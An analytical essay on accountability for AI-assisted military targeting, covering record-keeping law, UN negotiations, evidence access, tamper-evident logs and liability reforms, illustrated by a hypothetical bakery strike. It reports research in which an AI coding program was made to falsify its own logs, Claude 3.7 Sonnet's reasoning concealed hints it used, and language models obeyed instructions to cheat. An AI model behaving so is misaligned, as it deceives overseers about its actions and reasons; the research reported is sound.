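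Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording ..." throughout their lifetime. These include some systems used in policing, recruitment and education. But Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. The logging rule therefore does not cover a program used only to help choose bombing targets.

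The word "exclusively" leaves the Act with some indirect influence over military systems. If a company sells the same high-risk analysis platform to police forces and armies, it must build logging into the police version and may leave it in the military one. The army could still switch off the logging or delete the logs without breaching the Act. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights and democracy also excludes national defence.

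The voluntary commitments do cover military AI. A political declaration that the United States launched in 2023, and that more than 50 states have endorsed, calls for documentation that is "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". The declaration is not legally binding, and it calls for access only for a state's own personnel. A government could follow it fully and still refuse to show the bakery file to the victims' families or a foreign prosecutor.

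### Traceability in the UN talks

The UN talks on autonomous weapons came close to adopting an international text on traceability in 2026. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the group of government experts, had no wording on logs or traceability. It used "must" for states' duty to have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may violate IHL, but the weaker "should" for understandable interfaces, guidance and training. Under that draft, an armed force could have had a duty to investigate an incident without an express duty to save the data that would explain it.

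The draft that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as circulated on 7 July added traceability in paragraph 39(c). The ICRC argued that this paragraph, together with a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, implemented the existing prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks. If so, traceability is partly a way to comply with rules states have already accepted.

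The experts revised the draft again on 3 September, a day before they adopted their final report. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, the chair's summary of that report mentions both accountability measures and understanding the weapons' anticipated effects, but not traceability. This is a significant change for an investigator, because traceability helps to reconstruct an attack afterwards, and a crew could understand a weapon's likely effects before an attack without keeping any record of what it did.

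Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report does not fully reflect the progress made but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Türkiye's delegate disagreed, insisting in another United Nations transcript that the elements create no new legal obligations and should not be the basis for a binding instrument. The delegate also rejected any reading that would require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. A state that takes this position could accept a duty to investigate and still withhold the material that explains a system's mistake.

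The adopted definition might cover more decision-support systems than earlier drafts did. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" if the combination can pick out and attack a target on its own. Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that previous versions required the components to be functionally integrated. The chair thought the new phrase meant much the same, but Sari doubts it because the components that work together in a network of sensors, analytical programs and weapons can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the definition could include a program merely because it can contribute to an autonomous attack.

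On that reading, the software that flagged the bakery might count as part of an autonomous weapon if the air force connected it to a drone that could attack without approval. In the invented strike, the software could only advise, so the definition would not cover it. The same program could therefore fall under different rules depending on what it was connected to, although its scores would be just as important to an investigator in either case.

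The review conference in November did not restore traceability or make the text binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates weakened the mandate through the final night. At about 2:00 on Saturday 21 November, the proposed mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, JURIST reports, but the conference worked by consensus.

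As of December 2026, the adopted elements add no binding duty to keep a log, even for a fully autonomous weapon. The experts could still put traceability back in while they draft the instrument, but any state can block it.

### Getting hold of the records

A duty to keep records is of limited use to a prosecutor who cannot obtain them. In an American case, access to the records depends heavily on who requests them.

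| Who wants the records | Power to obtain them | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Military investigators | Can question service members and, with the right clearance, see secret files | The armed forces are investigating themselves |
| An American court-martial | The judge can order the government to produce evidence, and the parties can have companies subpoenaed | The government may offer a summary, or give up the charge to protect a secret |
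| A congressional committee | Can subpoena officials and companies | Members may not want to use the power, or may have to keep what they learn secret |
| A UN fact-finding mission | Can only ask | The state may not reply, as happened over Minab |
| A prosecutor in another country | Can ask for legal assistance | The United States can refuse on security grounds |
| The ICC | Can require help from its member states, within limits | The United States is not a member |

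Classifying a target file is often legitimate, because the file may reveal an informant or show an enemy how to avoid detection. But the prosecutor may not need the secret parts. To prove that the commander opened a warning about the bakery, for example, the prosecutor may need only the text of the warning, the time it was opened and her user name. A judge can then accept a version that hides how a satellite detected the building. Redaction is harder when the quality of the intelligence is in dispute, because the defence must be able to test whether the commander had good reason to rely on it.

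Some of the evidence may belong to a supplier. Under American rules, data that a contractor creates for government use are federal records if the contractor delivers them or the government has legal control of them. Suppose a contract gives the air force every target file but leaves the record of software updates with the company. Investigators could see that a target's score was 87, but might need a subpoena to find out whether an update the night before had raised it from 62. Contractors must generally keep contract records for three years after final payment, but that rule is designed for audits and does not clearly cover such technical data.

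Retention periods can also be too short for criminal cases. The EU AI Act generally requires logs to be kept for at least six months. If a six-month rule had applied to the Minab strike, the United States could have deleted the logs on 28 August 2026, 20 days before the UN mission published its report. Prosecutors have five years to charge dereliction of duty under American military law, and the ICC has no time limit for war crimes. A force that cannot keep all its data for decades could at least suspend deletion whenever a strike may have harmed civilians. This would not help if the first credible report of harm arrived after the data had been deleted, which could easily happen in a place like Somalia, where Amnesty's interviewees had never spoken to an American official.

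The ICC has less power to obtain documents from states than the Yugoslavia tribunal had. In 1997, the tribunal's appeals judges held in the Blaškić case that it could order states to produce documents, and that states could not simply refuse on grounds of national security. Member states must normally cooperate with the ICC, but Articles 72 and 93 of the Rome Statute let them withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm their national security.

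A state that wants to withhold a document must first try to reach a solution with the court, such as a summary, a redacted copy or a closed hearing. If that fails, the judges cannot force the state to hand over the document, but they can find that it is breaking its obligations and refer it to the Assembly of States Parties, which represents the court's member states, or in some cases to the UN Security Council. Article 72 also allows them to draw an inference about the fact in dispute, but convicting someone on that basis would be dangerous. If a government hides the log showing whether the commander watched the video, the judges may suspect it has something to conceal. But the commander did not choose to hide the log, and it might have supported her.

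Asking an ally may not help either. Britain, an ICC member, could hold American target files from a joint operation. If the United States had supplied them in confidence and refused to release them, Britain could tell the court under Article 73 that it could not provide them. American law has also restricted the transfer of classified information to the ICC since 2002.

Article 54 lets the prosecutor accept secret material on condition that it goes no further, so that investigators can use it to find other evidence. Such agreements nearly ended the court's first trial, that of Thomas Lubanga. The judges halted it in June 2008 because the prosecutor had more than 200 documents, most of them from the UN, that might have helped the defence but that he could not disclose. The trial could go ahead only after the sources agreed to let the judges see the documents. In a case about the bakery, the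 confidential document might be the log showing that the commander saw a score of 87, and the trial could not be fair unless her lawyer could read it too.

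## Designing a log that shows what people knew

Her lawyer might read all of that log and still not know what she had seen. Programmers write most logs to find faults in software. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), points out that an ordinary log entry helps a developer during a breakdown but isn't guaranteed to be complete. Such a log might show that the software compared a video with 40 phone signals and produced a score of 87, but the court needs to know whether the commander saw the 87, what else was on her screen, and what she concluded.

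Much of the guidance on AI records covers what the software did, not what people knew. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, asks developers to log an agent's inputs, tools, outputs and reasoning. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for AI agents, comes closer to what a prosecutor needs because it treats a human decision as evidence in itself. It would record who approved an action and with what authority, the information presented, the decision, the time and any changes the person made. Horvitz and colleagues had already applied the idea to war in 2021. They wrote that if a soldier breaks the law of war with an AI-enabled weapon, a tribunal should be able to re-create what happened from the records. They also wanted auditors to examine the person and the system together.

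### The fields of a decision record

A decision record links a system's output to what a named person saw, did and gave as reasons.

| Field | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Age and source of the data | Could old or weak data explain the mistake, and could the person see how old they were? |
| Model version and minimum score | Which software produced the output, and who decided that such a score was high enough? |
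| Output and confidence, as displayed | What did the person have in front of them? |
| Warnings shown and dismissed | Did anything alert the person to a risk with this building? |
| Other sources opened | Did the person look for a second opinion? |
| Time spent | Was there enough time to read or watch the material? |
| Reasons given | What did the person claim to believe at the time? |
| Approver | Who made the decision, and with what authority? |
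| Later corrections | When did anyone learn of the mistake, and who changed the file? |

*When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, also proposes that legal advisers document their decisions in a form that outsiders can review.

Designers could easily forget to log information as it was displayed. In the hospital study *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, researchers wanted to know which messages were in a doctor's inbox when an alert arrived. The logs kept no past versions of the inbox, so the researchers had to collect messages going back a year and work out which ones the doctor would still have had. A target file may change every hour, and a stored copy of the screen would spare investigators from having to reconstruct what the user saw.

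The record should also preserve how the display described the score. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt 2023) gives the example of a sensor that is 95 per cent confident it has found an enemy truck. That figure describes how well the object fits what the model learned, and cardboard wheels might fit just as well. A commander whose screen read "87% likely to be a workshop" had better reason to treat 87 as a probability than one whose instructors had told her it was only a ranking. Investigators therefore also need the commander's training materials.

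American courts already use similar evidence from hospitals. Tewfik, Minzter and colleagues (2025) write in *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* that an audit log can establish whether a doctor saw an important note immediately or hours later. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* describes a trial in which such data proved that a physician had gone back into a chart after the patient died and added that the patient had declined a heart test. But Tewfik and colleagues warn that the logs differ between vendors, contain inaccuracies, and may lack the detail to show what someone was doing.

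### Two records of the bakery strike

A thin record of the strike on the bakery might consist of one line:

> Building 0417. Probable rocket workshop, score 87. Analyst confirmed 13:54. Commander approved 14:06. Bomb released 14:10.

A full record of the same strike might look like this:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 13:41 | Software version 5.2 flags building 0417 as a probable rocket workshop. Score 87, minimum 80. Data: today's drone video, last week's phone signals, a satellite image nine months old |
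| 13:50 | Analyst opens the file. Stored screen: score 87, explanation "trucks at night", warning "image over six months old" |
| 13:52 | Analyst dismisses the warning and types "looks the same on today's video" |
| 13:54 | Analyst confirms the target |
| 13:56 | Commander opens the file. Stored screen: score 87, explanation "trucks at night", no warning |
| 13:57–14:03 | Commander plays the whole six-minute video |
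| 14:03–14:05 | Commander asks whether anyone lives there. Intelligence officer answers that the bakery closed in March and that the town register lists no residents |
| 14:06 | Commander approves and types "former bakery, no residents, trucks fit a workshop" |
| 14:10 | Aircraft releases one bomb |
| 17:30 | Damage report: working bakery, eleven dead. Analyst corrects the label, and the file keeps the old one |

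The thin record would be identical for all four commanders compared earlier, from the one who knew to the one who was misled. It would not show whether a commander spent the twelve minutes between the analyst's confirmation and her approval reading the file or doing something else. Without other evidence, a court would have to acquit all four of the charge of attacking civilians, and the innocent commander could not prove her innocence.

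The full record could clear her. It shows that she looked before approving the strike, and it makes it hard to argue that she knew families lived there, since the only answer she received was that nobody did. The warning about the old image appeared on the analyst's screen but not on hers. A prosecutor who read this before filing charges would probably not charge her, and would ask the intelligence officer why he believed the bakery had closed.

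If the video showed washing on the roof for 15 seconds, the record would prove that those seconds played on her screen, but it would still not prove that she noticed the washing. The Kabul investigators faced the same difficulty with a child the drone operators had not noticed.

For the other three commanders, a few entries would be different:

| The commander who approved | What the full record might contain instead | What a prosecutor would still have to prove |
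|---|---|---|
| knew it was a bakery with families above | A message reading "bakery, families upstairs", opened at 14:04 | That she read it and believed it |
| suspected it and went ahead | A question, "isn't this the bakery?", and an approval before any answer | That she still had the doubt when she approved, and that the charge covers recklessness |
| never checked | The file open for 20 seconds and the video unplayed | That nobody had briefed her in person, and that she had a duty to check |

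*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) recommends deciding which records would settle a claim before looking at any of them. It allows for the records to support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecided. The log can settle the claim "She played the whole video" but not "She believed it was a workshop", because, as Zhao notes, a recorded approval does not show what the approver understood. Fixing the tests in advance also makes it harder for investigators to read guilt into every entry once they know that eleven people died.

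### Recording a commander's intent in advance

In the earlier example, a general lowered the minimum score from 90 to 80 after reading a test report. This happened weeks before 13:41, so a log that begins at that time would not include the reason for the change. Devitt proposes a document that would record such decisions, called an *advance control directive*. It resembles the directives in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. A commander would prepare it with lawyers and technical experts, using simulations, before releasing a system that acts too fast or too slowly for people to supervise continuously.

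The directive would describe the system, the conditions in which it may operate, the missions it may carry out and the applicable law. It would set out the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk, and divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the system's users. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment and the records the system must keep.

Devitt is writing about autonomous systems, but an air force could require the same document for targeting software. The general would then have to write down, before the strike, the error rate he accepted. "I accept that four in ten of the added targets may be civilian" would be strong evidence of recklessness. If he had limited the lower score to isolated buildings outside the town, the directive would help him and show that whoever applied that score to the bakery had gone beyond his order.

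Devitt cites extensive evidence that patients' directives often fail to achieve what the patients wanted, because illness rarely follows the course anyone imagined. War is at least as unpredictable, so the general's directive may fail for the same reason. The law also gives more weight to a patient's directive if the patient was well informed and had discussed it repeatedly with doctors. A court should likewise ask what the general's advisers had told him, so his directive should include the test report and the earlier drafts. Otherwise, a commander who expects prosecutors to read the directive may write only a promise to respect the law.

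### Proving that nobody changed the record

A state could still rewrite the log after the strike. The usual protection is a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always produce the same code, while changing a single letter produces a completely different one. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each code from the new entry and the previous code together:

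*h*₁ = H(entry 1), *h*₂ = H(entry 2, *h*₁), *h*₃ = H(entry 3, *h*₂), and so on.

A toy hash chain can use two-digit codes. Each code is calculated by multiplying the previous code by three, adding the new entry and keeping the last two digits. The chain starts from zero, and the entries are the score (87), the number of warnings dismissed (1) and the minute of approval (6). The codes are 87, 62 and 92. If someone later changes the score to 95 to make the commander's trust look more reasonable, recalculating the codes gives 95, 86 and 64. These don't match the stored codes, so the change is visible. With only 100 possible codes, a forger could quickly find other entries that also end in 92. A standard hash such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, which makes that impractical.

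But someone who controls the whole log can change the score and recalculate every later code. To guard against this, the air force can send its latest code to an outside body every hour. If that body holds 92 and the log now ends in 64, somebody has altered the log. The outside body learns nothing about the target from the code, and a forger has at most an hour to alter a new entry undetected.

Deposits also help if someone cuts off the end of the log. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a design for AI assistants that can see a user's screen, reports that its hash chain still passes the check when the newest entries are missing. In the bakery record, the missing entry could be the 17:30 damage report. If the outside body already held the code for that entry, the state could not credibly claim that the log ended at 14:10.

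Neither the hash chain nor the deposit can show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by making an AI coding program falsify its own log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the AI model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

Entries can also be missing without any fraud. In the same study, a widely used coding program saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs. For instance, if the model sent a request for several actions at once, the program rejected it and recorded neither the request nor the rejection, leaving a log with no visible sign that anything was missing.

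Zhao gives a short proof that examining such a log cannot reveal whether an improper action went unrecorded. The log would be the same if every action was proper as it would be if there had also been one improper action that the system did not record.

A second record, kept by a system that the logging software cannot control, can reveal alterations to a log. When Dai and colleagues compared coding programs' logs with a separate record of the messages to and from the model, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In another set of logs, panels of three readers who had only the logs and decided by majority spotted 37 per cent of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the unaltered logs. These rates might be different for targeting software, but the same method would work. If an aircraft's own computer recorded four bomb releases and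 the targeting log contains three approvals, an investigator knows to look for a fourth approval. Neither record would include a warning that someone gave the commander in a corridor, so proving it would still take a witness.

### A proposal from 2013 and later work

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed using sealed records of this kind to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. Gubrud and Altmann wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want such a ban. Inspectors cannot confirm that a drone will never attack by itself, because its owner could install new software the next day, so Gubrud and Altmann wanted to check after each attack whether a person had been in control.

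The operator's console would store the video and data shown on it, the operator's commands, and a film of the operator's hands on the controls. Codes, perhaps held in physical keys, would identify the operator and the responsible commander. A "glass box", so called because its design would be public, would calculate a hash of the record and add the time. The state would keep the record, and a treaty organisation would collect the hashes during inspections. Another glass box on the weapon would record the launch, which would have to come after the command from the console. If questions arose about an attack, the state would hand over its record, and the organisation would check it against the hash.

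The scheme would give good evidence that a human had ordered an attack. However, all four commanders in the bakery example ordered the attack, so film of a commander's hands would not distinguish the guilty from the innocent. The stored display would be more useful, but the main record would cover only the period just before and during target selection and the order to fire. With decision-support software, the important moment may have come weeks earlier, and the record would miss evidence like the analyst's note reported after the Minab strike. For a criminal case, the air force would also need to seal every version of the target file.

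Altmann (2024) develops the plan further in *Verification Is Possible*. The treaty organisation would choose attacks at random or because something looked suspicious, and would request the records once they no longer mattered to the fighting, probably within about a year. Willing states could start now, before there is any treaty, by having a trusted intermediary hold the hashes. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to study systematically how states might cheat.

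Investigators can gather some evidence without a state's cooperation. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests examining crashed drones for flight logs, images and components. A drone that apparently could not receive remote commands probably acted alone. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Fragments of the bomb that hit the bakery also could not show what was on the commander's screen.

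### How a full record can mislead

Even a complete and unaltered record can give a false impression of what someone thought. Many programs make users choose a reason from a menu, but hospitals have learned that the choice may mean little. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied American doctors who overrode computer warnings about dangerous combinations of drugs. In 121 cases, the override was reasonable and the doctor chose "will monitor as recommended", but the patients' charts showed that the doctor had done so in only 43 of them. The sample came from the doctors who overrode warnings most often, so others may have been more careful.

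*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides of medication alerts at two Saudi hospitals. The recorded reason was "physician approved override" in 43 per cent and "no overridden reason selected" in 38 per cent. Letting people type their own reasons did not help much, since about two-thirds of the 13,461 typed entries were gibberish such as "Gjgfh".

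A commander's "target reviewed and approved" would be just as uninformative. More specific reasons are useful because an investigator can check them against what the commander did, as Slight and colleagues did with the charts. If she chose "second source checked" but never opened one, the reason was false, and her choice suggests she knew she was supposed to check. Compulsory clicks are also limited evidence. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an assistant whose users must click to acknowledge its reports. The click proves that someone responded to the report, but not that they read it.

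An AI system might also write the reasons itself. If it drafts "trucks deliver parts at night, no civilians observed" and the commander clicks "accept", the sentence looks like her reasoning, but she may not have read it. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot, when asked about military record-keeping, suggested that language models could document communications and compliance. The paper doubts that a language model is suitable for logging, but says one might be able to process existing reports. At the least, the record should identify who or what wrote each sentence, and keep the draft and any edits. If the commander deleted "no civilians observed" before approving the strike, a court would learn more from that deletion than from the rest of the text.

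Investigators may want to run the software again to see whether it produced the score of 87. It may give a different answer because the supplier has updated the model, the data have changed, or the program makes some choices at random. Rounding can have the same effect. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A large system may add its numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting small difference can change a word in a language model's answer and then everything after it.

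A failed replay does not prove that the log is false. If 100 new runs give scores between 84 and 89, the recorded 87 is believable, but if all the scores are below 60, someone has to explain why. In the case against the commander, the stored screen matters more than any replay because it shows what she relied on. Replays are more useful against the general or the supplier, who could have tested the software before the war and learned how often it was wrong.

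The explanation on her screen, "trucks at night", may not reflect how the software reached its score. Investigators can test it by removing the trucks from the data and running the program again. If the score barely changes, the trucks were not the main reason. Written explanations from language models can be unreliable too. In tests Anthropic published in 2025, its researchers slipped hints into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. In 2021, Horvitz and colleagues had listed ways to measure the reliability of such explanations among the research still needed. A false explanation can still support the commander's defence, because she may honestly have believed it. It is more damaging to a supplier that knew its explanations were unreliable and sold them as the system's reasons.

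People also change what they write when they expect someone to judge it. Before hospitals automated their records, some anaesthetists drew blood pressure as smooth parallel lines, known to colleagues as "train tracks", which suggested that the operation had gone well. Tewfik and colleagues note that real readings vary much more. They also report that courts give little weight to accounts written afterwards, and that automatic records can help to refute a claim of negligence. Automatic recording would not prevent all such behaviour in a targeting cell. If officers learn that six minutes of viewing looks better than 20 seconds, some will leave the video playing while they do something else. Officers will also discuss their doubts where no system records them if prosecutors treat every typed doubt as a confession.

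An air force could test whether its officers read target files by occasionally adding a file with a known mistake, such as a bakery labelled as a workshop, and withdrawing it before anyone could order a strike. A commander who had caught 18 of 20 such mistakes would have good evidence that she took her reviews seriously.

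## Proposals to stop AI from serving as an excuse

A commander who missed most of the planted mistakes might be overworked, or she might have discovered that a machine makes it easier to approve a doubtful strike. Many reformers worry about the second possibility, and psychologists have begun to measure how people behave when they can put part of the blame on a machine.

### Do people hide behind machines?

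*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments on cheating through a machine. In the first, 597 people watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one US cent per point reported. The true total was 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the numbers themselves, while the others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

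| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Typed in the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number, such as "if 1, report 6" | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, with 801 people, those assigned a program could decline to use it. About half used it, and their honesty fell in much the same way. The researchers set a low threshold for dishonesty, counting anyone who moved the dial even one notch from "maximize accuracy", but the main results also held when they compared the numbers reported. People who would not lie themselves were willing to ask for profit and let the program report false numbers.

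A human assistant can provide a similar excuse. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked people and AI systems to cheat about equally often. In a version about tax, they wanted an AI to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a person to declare 85.0 per cent. Language models from 2023 and 2024 were much more likely than people to obey. They carried out about 60 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die task, while human assistants carried out about 25 to 40 per cent.

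A general who hints that his staff should overlook signs of civilians risks a refusal, and anyone who refuses may later testify. A prosecutor is less likely to have such a witness if the general used software instead, although Köbis and colleagues add that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

The results apply best to the general who lowered the minimum score for targets. The instruction "find more targets" is like the dial, because it lets him ask for a result without saying which mistakes he will accept. The results apply poorly to the commander in the bakery strike, because she received advice from the software instead of giving it instructions. She also may not have known the truth, whereas the participants had seen every die. The participants were playing for cents, with no superior officer, no enemy and no lives at stake. The experiments make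 it plausible that some officers would prefer a vague setting, but they cannot show why a particular general chose one.

*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) offers a closer military parallel. Cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack when civilians might be at risk, and in some rounds an aggressive or a cautious AI advised them. The advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible with either kind of AI. Yet an indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens, rose in those same cases. Cadets' reports of how responsible they feel may therefore be a poor guide to how much control they feel they have.

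People who care about others may have the most need for AI as an excuse to act selfishly. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants who involved an AI in dividing money gave the other person significantly less. Those who normally cared more about others were more likely to involve the AI.

None of this gives a legal defence to a commander who knew about the families. But an officer who wants to feel less responsible may also avoid learning the facts, which could make intent harder for a prosecutor to prove.

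### Recklessness as enough

The commander who suspected that the building was a bakery but attacked anyway would probably escape conviction at the ICC because she did not know it was one. States could close that gap by making it a crime to attack a person or building while aware of a substantial risk that the target is civilian, without a good reason for taking that risk.

Judges are unlikely to make this change by themselves. In *Katanga*, the ICC declined to extend liability to people who merely accept a risk, as Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, challenges the claim that other tribunals' decisions make recklessness sufficient for war crimes in general.

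An amendment to Article 8 of the Rome Statute, which lists war crimes, would settle the matter, but only for the member states that accepted it. A national legislature could act sooner. Congress, for example, could add reckless attacks to the War Crimes Act, which would also cover civilian officials. Either change would apply only to later attacks, so neither would help in a case about Minab.

Military lawyers could object that commanders take risks with every strike, and that judges who know how an attack ended will too easily call the risk unjustified. The rule's wording can limit that danger. In the 2004 Blaškić appeal, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a person who orders an attack must have been aware of a substantial likelihood of a crime, not just any risk of one, to be guilty. Judges would also consider how urgent the attack was, as they would for the officials who reportedly ignored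 the warnings before Minab.

The new crime should also concern the target, not the people nearby. A commander may lawfully attack a workshop knowing that a neighbour might die, provided the expected harm is not excessive. A loosely worded crime of recklessly harming civilians would cover many of these lawful attacks.

The reform would do little about the commander who never checked, since she was unaware of the risk. The ICRC commentary that Crootof quotes describes a failure to seek precise information as culpable negligence that deserves at least disciplinary punishment. A lesser military offence, such as dereliction of duty in American law, suits that fault better than a war crime.

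### Knowledge instead of purpose in genocide

*AI and Dolus Specialis*, a student blog post from the Fordham International Law Journal prompted by the war in Gaza, addresses genocide. It argues that opaque software makes it hard to infer from an attack whether anyone had the purpose of destroying a group. It proposes convicting people of genocide if they knew that their actions were contributing to a wider plan that could destroy the group. The post responds to the worry that this would dilute the gravest of crimes by arguing that substantial certainty of such consequences is still a high mental state to prove.

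The reply is fair, but the proposal changes the law to solve a problem that is mainly about evidence. Even if the software is too opaque to show why it picked one man, investigators could still look for the government's purpose for the campaign in orders, speeches and the pattern of destruction. The prosecutor would also still have to prove that a genocidal plan existed, because a person can know of a plan only if someone else has one.

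Customary law already holds some people liable for aiding genocide when they knew of another person's genocidal intent but did not share it. In 2004, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges found the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić guilty of aiding and abetting the genocide at Srebrenica on that basis, without redefining what it means to commit genocide. "Accessory" also seems a more accurate description than "perpetrator" for an officer who knowingly supplies targets for someone else's plan.

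### Punishment or payment without proof of fault

Under strict criminal liability, a court could convict without proof of intent, knowledge, recklessness or even negligence. Scharf and Bazzy discuss a version by Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake, who use the extended form of joint criminal enterprise to argue that taking part in an AI-supported military system should be enough to convict. Scharf and Bazzy reply that this doctrine cannot support liability without any fault, because it requires the crimes to be foreseeable. They add that the court trying Khmer Rouge crimes in Cambodia refused to apply it, holding that customary law did not recognise it in 1975.

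Scharf and Bazzy's broader objection is that strict liability would remove fault from crimes that carry a heavy moral stigma. It would also require a new treaty and an amended Rome Statute, and governments could use the negotiations to weaken the protections civilians already have. Their alternative, digital subordinates, has its own problems, but they are right about strict liability, because it would give a commander who watched the whole video and asked for a second source the same conviction as one who knew about the families.

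Supporters could answer that commanders would then refuse to use unreliable software, and some might. But a commander in the middle of a war may have no other system, and the general or minister who could replace it would be liable only if the law extended to people at that level. It makes more sense to hold the state liable.

Crootof proposed "war torts" for autonomous weapons, which would make the state liable for harm even where nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a civil wrong for which the person responsible pays compensation. Crootof thinks nobody should face criminal punishment in such cases. War torts would give victims a remedy that does not depend on what an individual knew, but they would not close the legal gap or the evidence gap in a criminal case.

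The benefit depends on what the families would have to prove. States already owe reparation for violations of IHL. If a scheme covered only those violations, both families would still get nothing if the mistake about the bakery was reasonable. A broader scheme could require payment whenever an attack hits civilians by mistake, even if the mistake was reasonable.

Critics can fairly say that a rich state would treat the payments as a cost of war while the officers kept their jobs. Whether that happens depends partly on the size of the payments. Suppose one strike in 1,000 goes as wrong as the bakery strike, and a second check costing $2,000 per target would prevent it. Checking 1,000 targets costs $2 million. If the state owes $500,000 for each of the eleven deaths, checking avoids $5.5 million in payments. If it owes $5,000 for each, checking avoids $55,000 and looks like a waste of money.

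Compensation also depends on the state's willingness to pay, because foreign courts usually grant it immunity and the International Court of Justice can hear a case against it only with its consent. A national compensation law would avoid both problems, though the state would then be judging claims against itself. Even if the state paid, a prosecutor could still charge a commander who acted knowingly.

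### A named approver with a real choice

An armed force could require one named person to approve each AI-supported strike and record the reasons. This would address the evidence gap, because the prosecutor would know whom to question.

But the named person may have had no real choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions, and software blocked any it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

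The participants had no special expertise and flew no real drone, and feeling responsible is different from being guilty. Still, the result suggests that having a few real alternatives matters more than having a long list of options. Participants could also reject every action, but few did, perhaps because rejection would not have saved the drone. Rejecting a target, by contrast, leaves the building standing, so somebody can check it afterwards. But rejection is not a real alternative if the analyst has a quota to meet or expects a reprimand for saying no.

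A useful rule would therefore let the approver reject or postpone a target without penalty, and it would name whoever set the quota and the minimum score. It should also make that person state explicit selection criteria instead of a goal. In the die experiments, far more people stayed honest when they had to write out what the program should report than when they turned a dial. An order to "include buildings that score above 80, of which four in ten may be civilian" is harder to sign than one to "increase output". *Tempted to cheat?*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview about those experiments, also calls for interfaces that make it harder for people to shift responsibility to the machine.

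The commander who never checked would then have to either open the file, leave the reason blank, or make one up. An invented reason could support a charge of making a false official statement, but it would not prove that she knew about the bakery.

### Drawing conclusions from missing records

If an armed force must keep these records and cannot produce one, a court could assume that the missing record was damaging, which lawyers call an adverse inference. This would address the evidence gap and give the armed force a reason to keep its logs, but the commander on trial may not be the person who lost them.

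Article 67 of the Rome Statute, which is also an obstacle to Cho's presumption of recklessness, forbids "any reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal". A rule that presumed the commander's guilt unless she produced the log would reverse that burden. Even an optional inference from a missing log could convict the wrong person. Suppose investigators examine 100 strikes on civilian buildings, and the commander knew the building was civilian in 20 of them. Suppose the log is missing in half of those 20 cases and in 5 per cent of the other 80. Then 14 logs are missing, and in four of those cases the commander did not know.

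If a log were missing, the probability that the commander knew would then rise from 20 to about 71 per cent. This might satisfy a civil court, which decides what is more likely than not. A criminal court that convicted on this evidence would be wrong in four cases out of 14. If the state withheld every log to protect its secrets, a missing log would leave the probability at 20 per cent.

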